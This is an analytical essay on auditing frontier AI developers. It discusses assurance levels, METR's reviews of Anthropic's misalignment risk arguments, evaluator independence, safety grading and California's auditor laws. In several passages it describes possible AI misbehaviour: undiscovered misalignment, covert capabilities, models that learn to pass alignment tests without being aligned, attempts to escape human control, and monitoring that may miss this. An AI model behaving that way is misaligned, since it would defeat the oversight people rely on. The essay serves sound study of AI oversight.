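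*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is more ambitious. Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now leads an institute that promotes independent auditing. The paper defines auditing as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, and sets out four *AI Assurance Levels*:

| Level | Access | What the auditor could conclude |
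|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-limited, with much information taken on trust | Claims about a particular system look sound if the company has been honest |
| 2 | More internal information and less reliance on the company's statements | Claims about the company's wider practices look sound too |
| 3 and 4 | Deeper access, building up to continuous checks designed to withstand deception | The claims would hold even if the company were trying to mislead; level 4 is meant to be strong enough for a treaty |

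Level 1 roughly describes the best existing practice, and the paper treats level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As with SILs, a reader can ask which level an audit reached. But unlike a SIL, which describes the safety function, an assurance level describes how thorough the audit was, so a dangerous model could have a level 4 audit that accurately reports the danger.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

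A series of METR reviews of Anthropic is the closest thing to a published assessment of an AI developer's safety argument. One review, from October 2026, concerns *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The section under review, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, makes eight claims in support of the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low:

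| Subject | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Hidden ability | 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Aims | 2. Known misalignment should do little harm. 3. Severe, undiscovered misalignment across a model's behavior is very unlikely. 4. Undiscovered misalignment limited to certain contexts should do little harm |
| Safeguards | 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-limited misalignment. 6. They are "somewhat likely" to do so for undiscovered misalignment across a model's behavior |
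| Coverage | 7. The analysis of threats is sufficient. 8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds in misalignment is low |

Claim 6 is modest for the worst case, in which a model is misaligned throughout without anyone knowing, so the argument for that case depends heavily on claim 3. Anthropic supports claim 3 with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how it trained its current models, and its alignment tests.

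For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without employee-level access. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and says its conclusions did not change.

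The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

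An engineer would call this conclusion sound but poorly traced to its evidence. The reviewers thought the evidence offered for the top-level claim was insufficient, and accepted the claim mainly on other grounds, which weaken each time Anthropic trains a more capable model. An outsider who knew only that METR "agreed" might expect the agreement to carry over to the next model, but there is little reason it should.

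The review was also limited because nobody traced a claim back to a raw record. A reviewer who only reads a report can find a gap in the argument or an overconfident inference, but can't easily discover that a log is incomplete or that a test ran on the wrong version.

### What more access changed

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about the model, and METR found that Anthropic's report had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticized the survey's small sample and its framing, and recommended more detailed answer options. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model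 had automated a key field.

One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey, and no reader of the published summary could have caught this one.

METR's access has grown, though its freedom to publish what it learns has not always kept up:

| METR's work | Evidence it used | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, other internal material, written and spoken answers | Some of the evidence remained private |
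| Pilot study of four companies, February to March 2026 | Participation by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No important undisclosed redactions |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto; it redacted nothing |
| Automated research review, November 2026 | Private report, internal data and interviews over about 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

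For the first of these, METR asked follow-up questions while Anthropic was still drafting, and both documents went through several revisions. That probably improved Anthropic's report, but it also meant METR was partly editing the work it was judging. The four-company study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), looked at the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, a risk that reviews tied to a public release can miss.

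In the November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research. A companion report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could state its estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. That may well be true, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment, as they used to have to trust Anthropic's.

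### How independent is METR?

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like that of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can also publish without approval, subject to redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

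Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would generally have to step aside. METR takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

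METR's record counts against the harshest version of this criticism. It published an unflattering review that Anthropic could have vetoed, and it disagreed with the company about a threshold just before a planned stock market listing. But Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. A bank can't turn away its examiners, while Mother Jones notes that access for groups like METR depends on company policy. METR formally meets IEC 61508's strictest requirement for independence because it is a separate organization, but the standard also entitles an assessor to see everything relevant, a right no AI evaluator has.

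### Grading from outside

Most outsiders have no access and have to work from documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies this way twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

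This is enough to find some broken links. The index reports that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It also tracks changes between editions, including retreats from promises to pause.

The grades are best read as a measure of what companies have published and promised, with some evidence of what they do. The graders can't inspect test logs, so a company would get credit for a badly run test that it described well, and would score poorly if it did careful work but published nothing. The survey answers are self-reported. The grades also predate xAI's removal of its numerical limits and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Two of the 37 indicators measure cooperation with the Institute's own projects: whether a company answered the survey, and whether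 it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the Institute organized.

### California's auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. According to Random Lengths News, Governor Newsom signed two laws on this in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

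The two laws cover who may audit and how auditors should behave, but do not cover whether a developer has to let an auditor in. Recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state, not the companies, would set the baseline standards. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are proposals, and lawmakers removed an audit requirement from SB 53 only a year earlier.

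The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains why California started with so little. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government could check. The report calls the law a critical first step but says California needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment. Few people are qualified to check AI developers, and the developers keep hiring them. The report discloses that, since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

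### Auditing against a weak standard

Suppose the boiler's makers had required the controller to shut off the fuel before the pressure reached 12 bar. An auditor could check every link, find every test record in order and certify full compliance, but the vessel would still burst at a little over 10 bar. AI developers write their own frameworks, so a review could likewise find full compliance with inadequate requirements. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" would almost certainly pass.

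This is a good objection to compliance reviews on their own, but a weaker one to auditing in general. Many disputes over AI commitments have been about plain facts, such as which model a company tested and whether it ran a promised evaluation. An auditor could settle those even under a badly written framework. An honest auditor would also have to report which clauses nobody could check, and a list of those would embarrass a company more than a vague sentence deep in a long document does.

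Auditors can also use a standard other than the company's. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum acceptable risk, so METR couldn't check whether Anthropic was within a limit. It asked instead whether the risk was low and whether the evidence showed it. This is much closer to an IEC assessment than to an audit of procedures. Brundage and colleagues include outside standards in their definition for the same reason.

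It is unclear where the outside standard would come from. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She thinks outside reviewers could be valuable, but points out that companies make few structured claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them. She wants companies to publish the underlying evidence, because people can't develop standards from judgments they can't inspect. Her argument also applies to California's plan, since a state agency would face the same gaps in the science.

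Cotra is persuasive about loss of control but much less so about the rest of the chain. Auditors have decades of experience checking who can copy a sensitive file, whether a monitoring system keeps its logs, and whether the person who approved a decision had the authority to do so. They could start on those checks now, using established standards, while researchers work on how to measure a model's aims. The danger is that a company would get a clean opinion on its access controls and let the public take it for a verdict on the model. An auditor can guard against that by giving a separate opinion on each part and writing "no opinion" where the methods don't yet exist.
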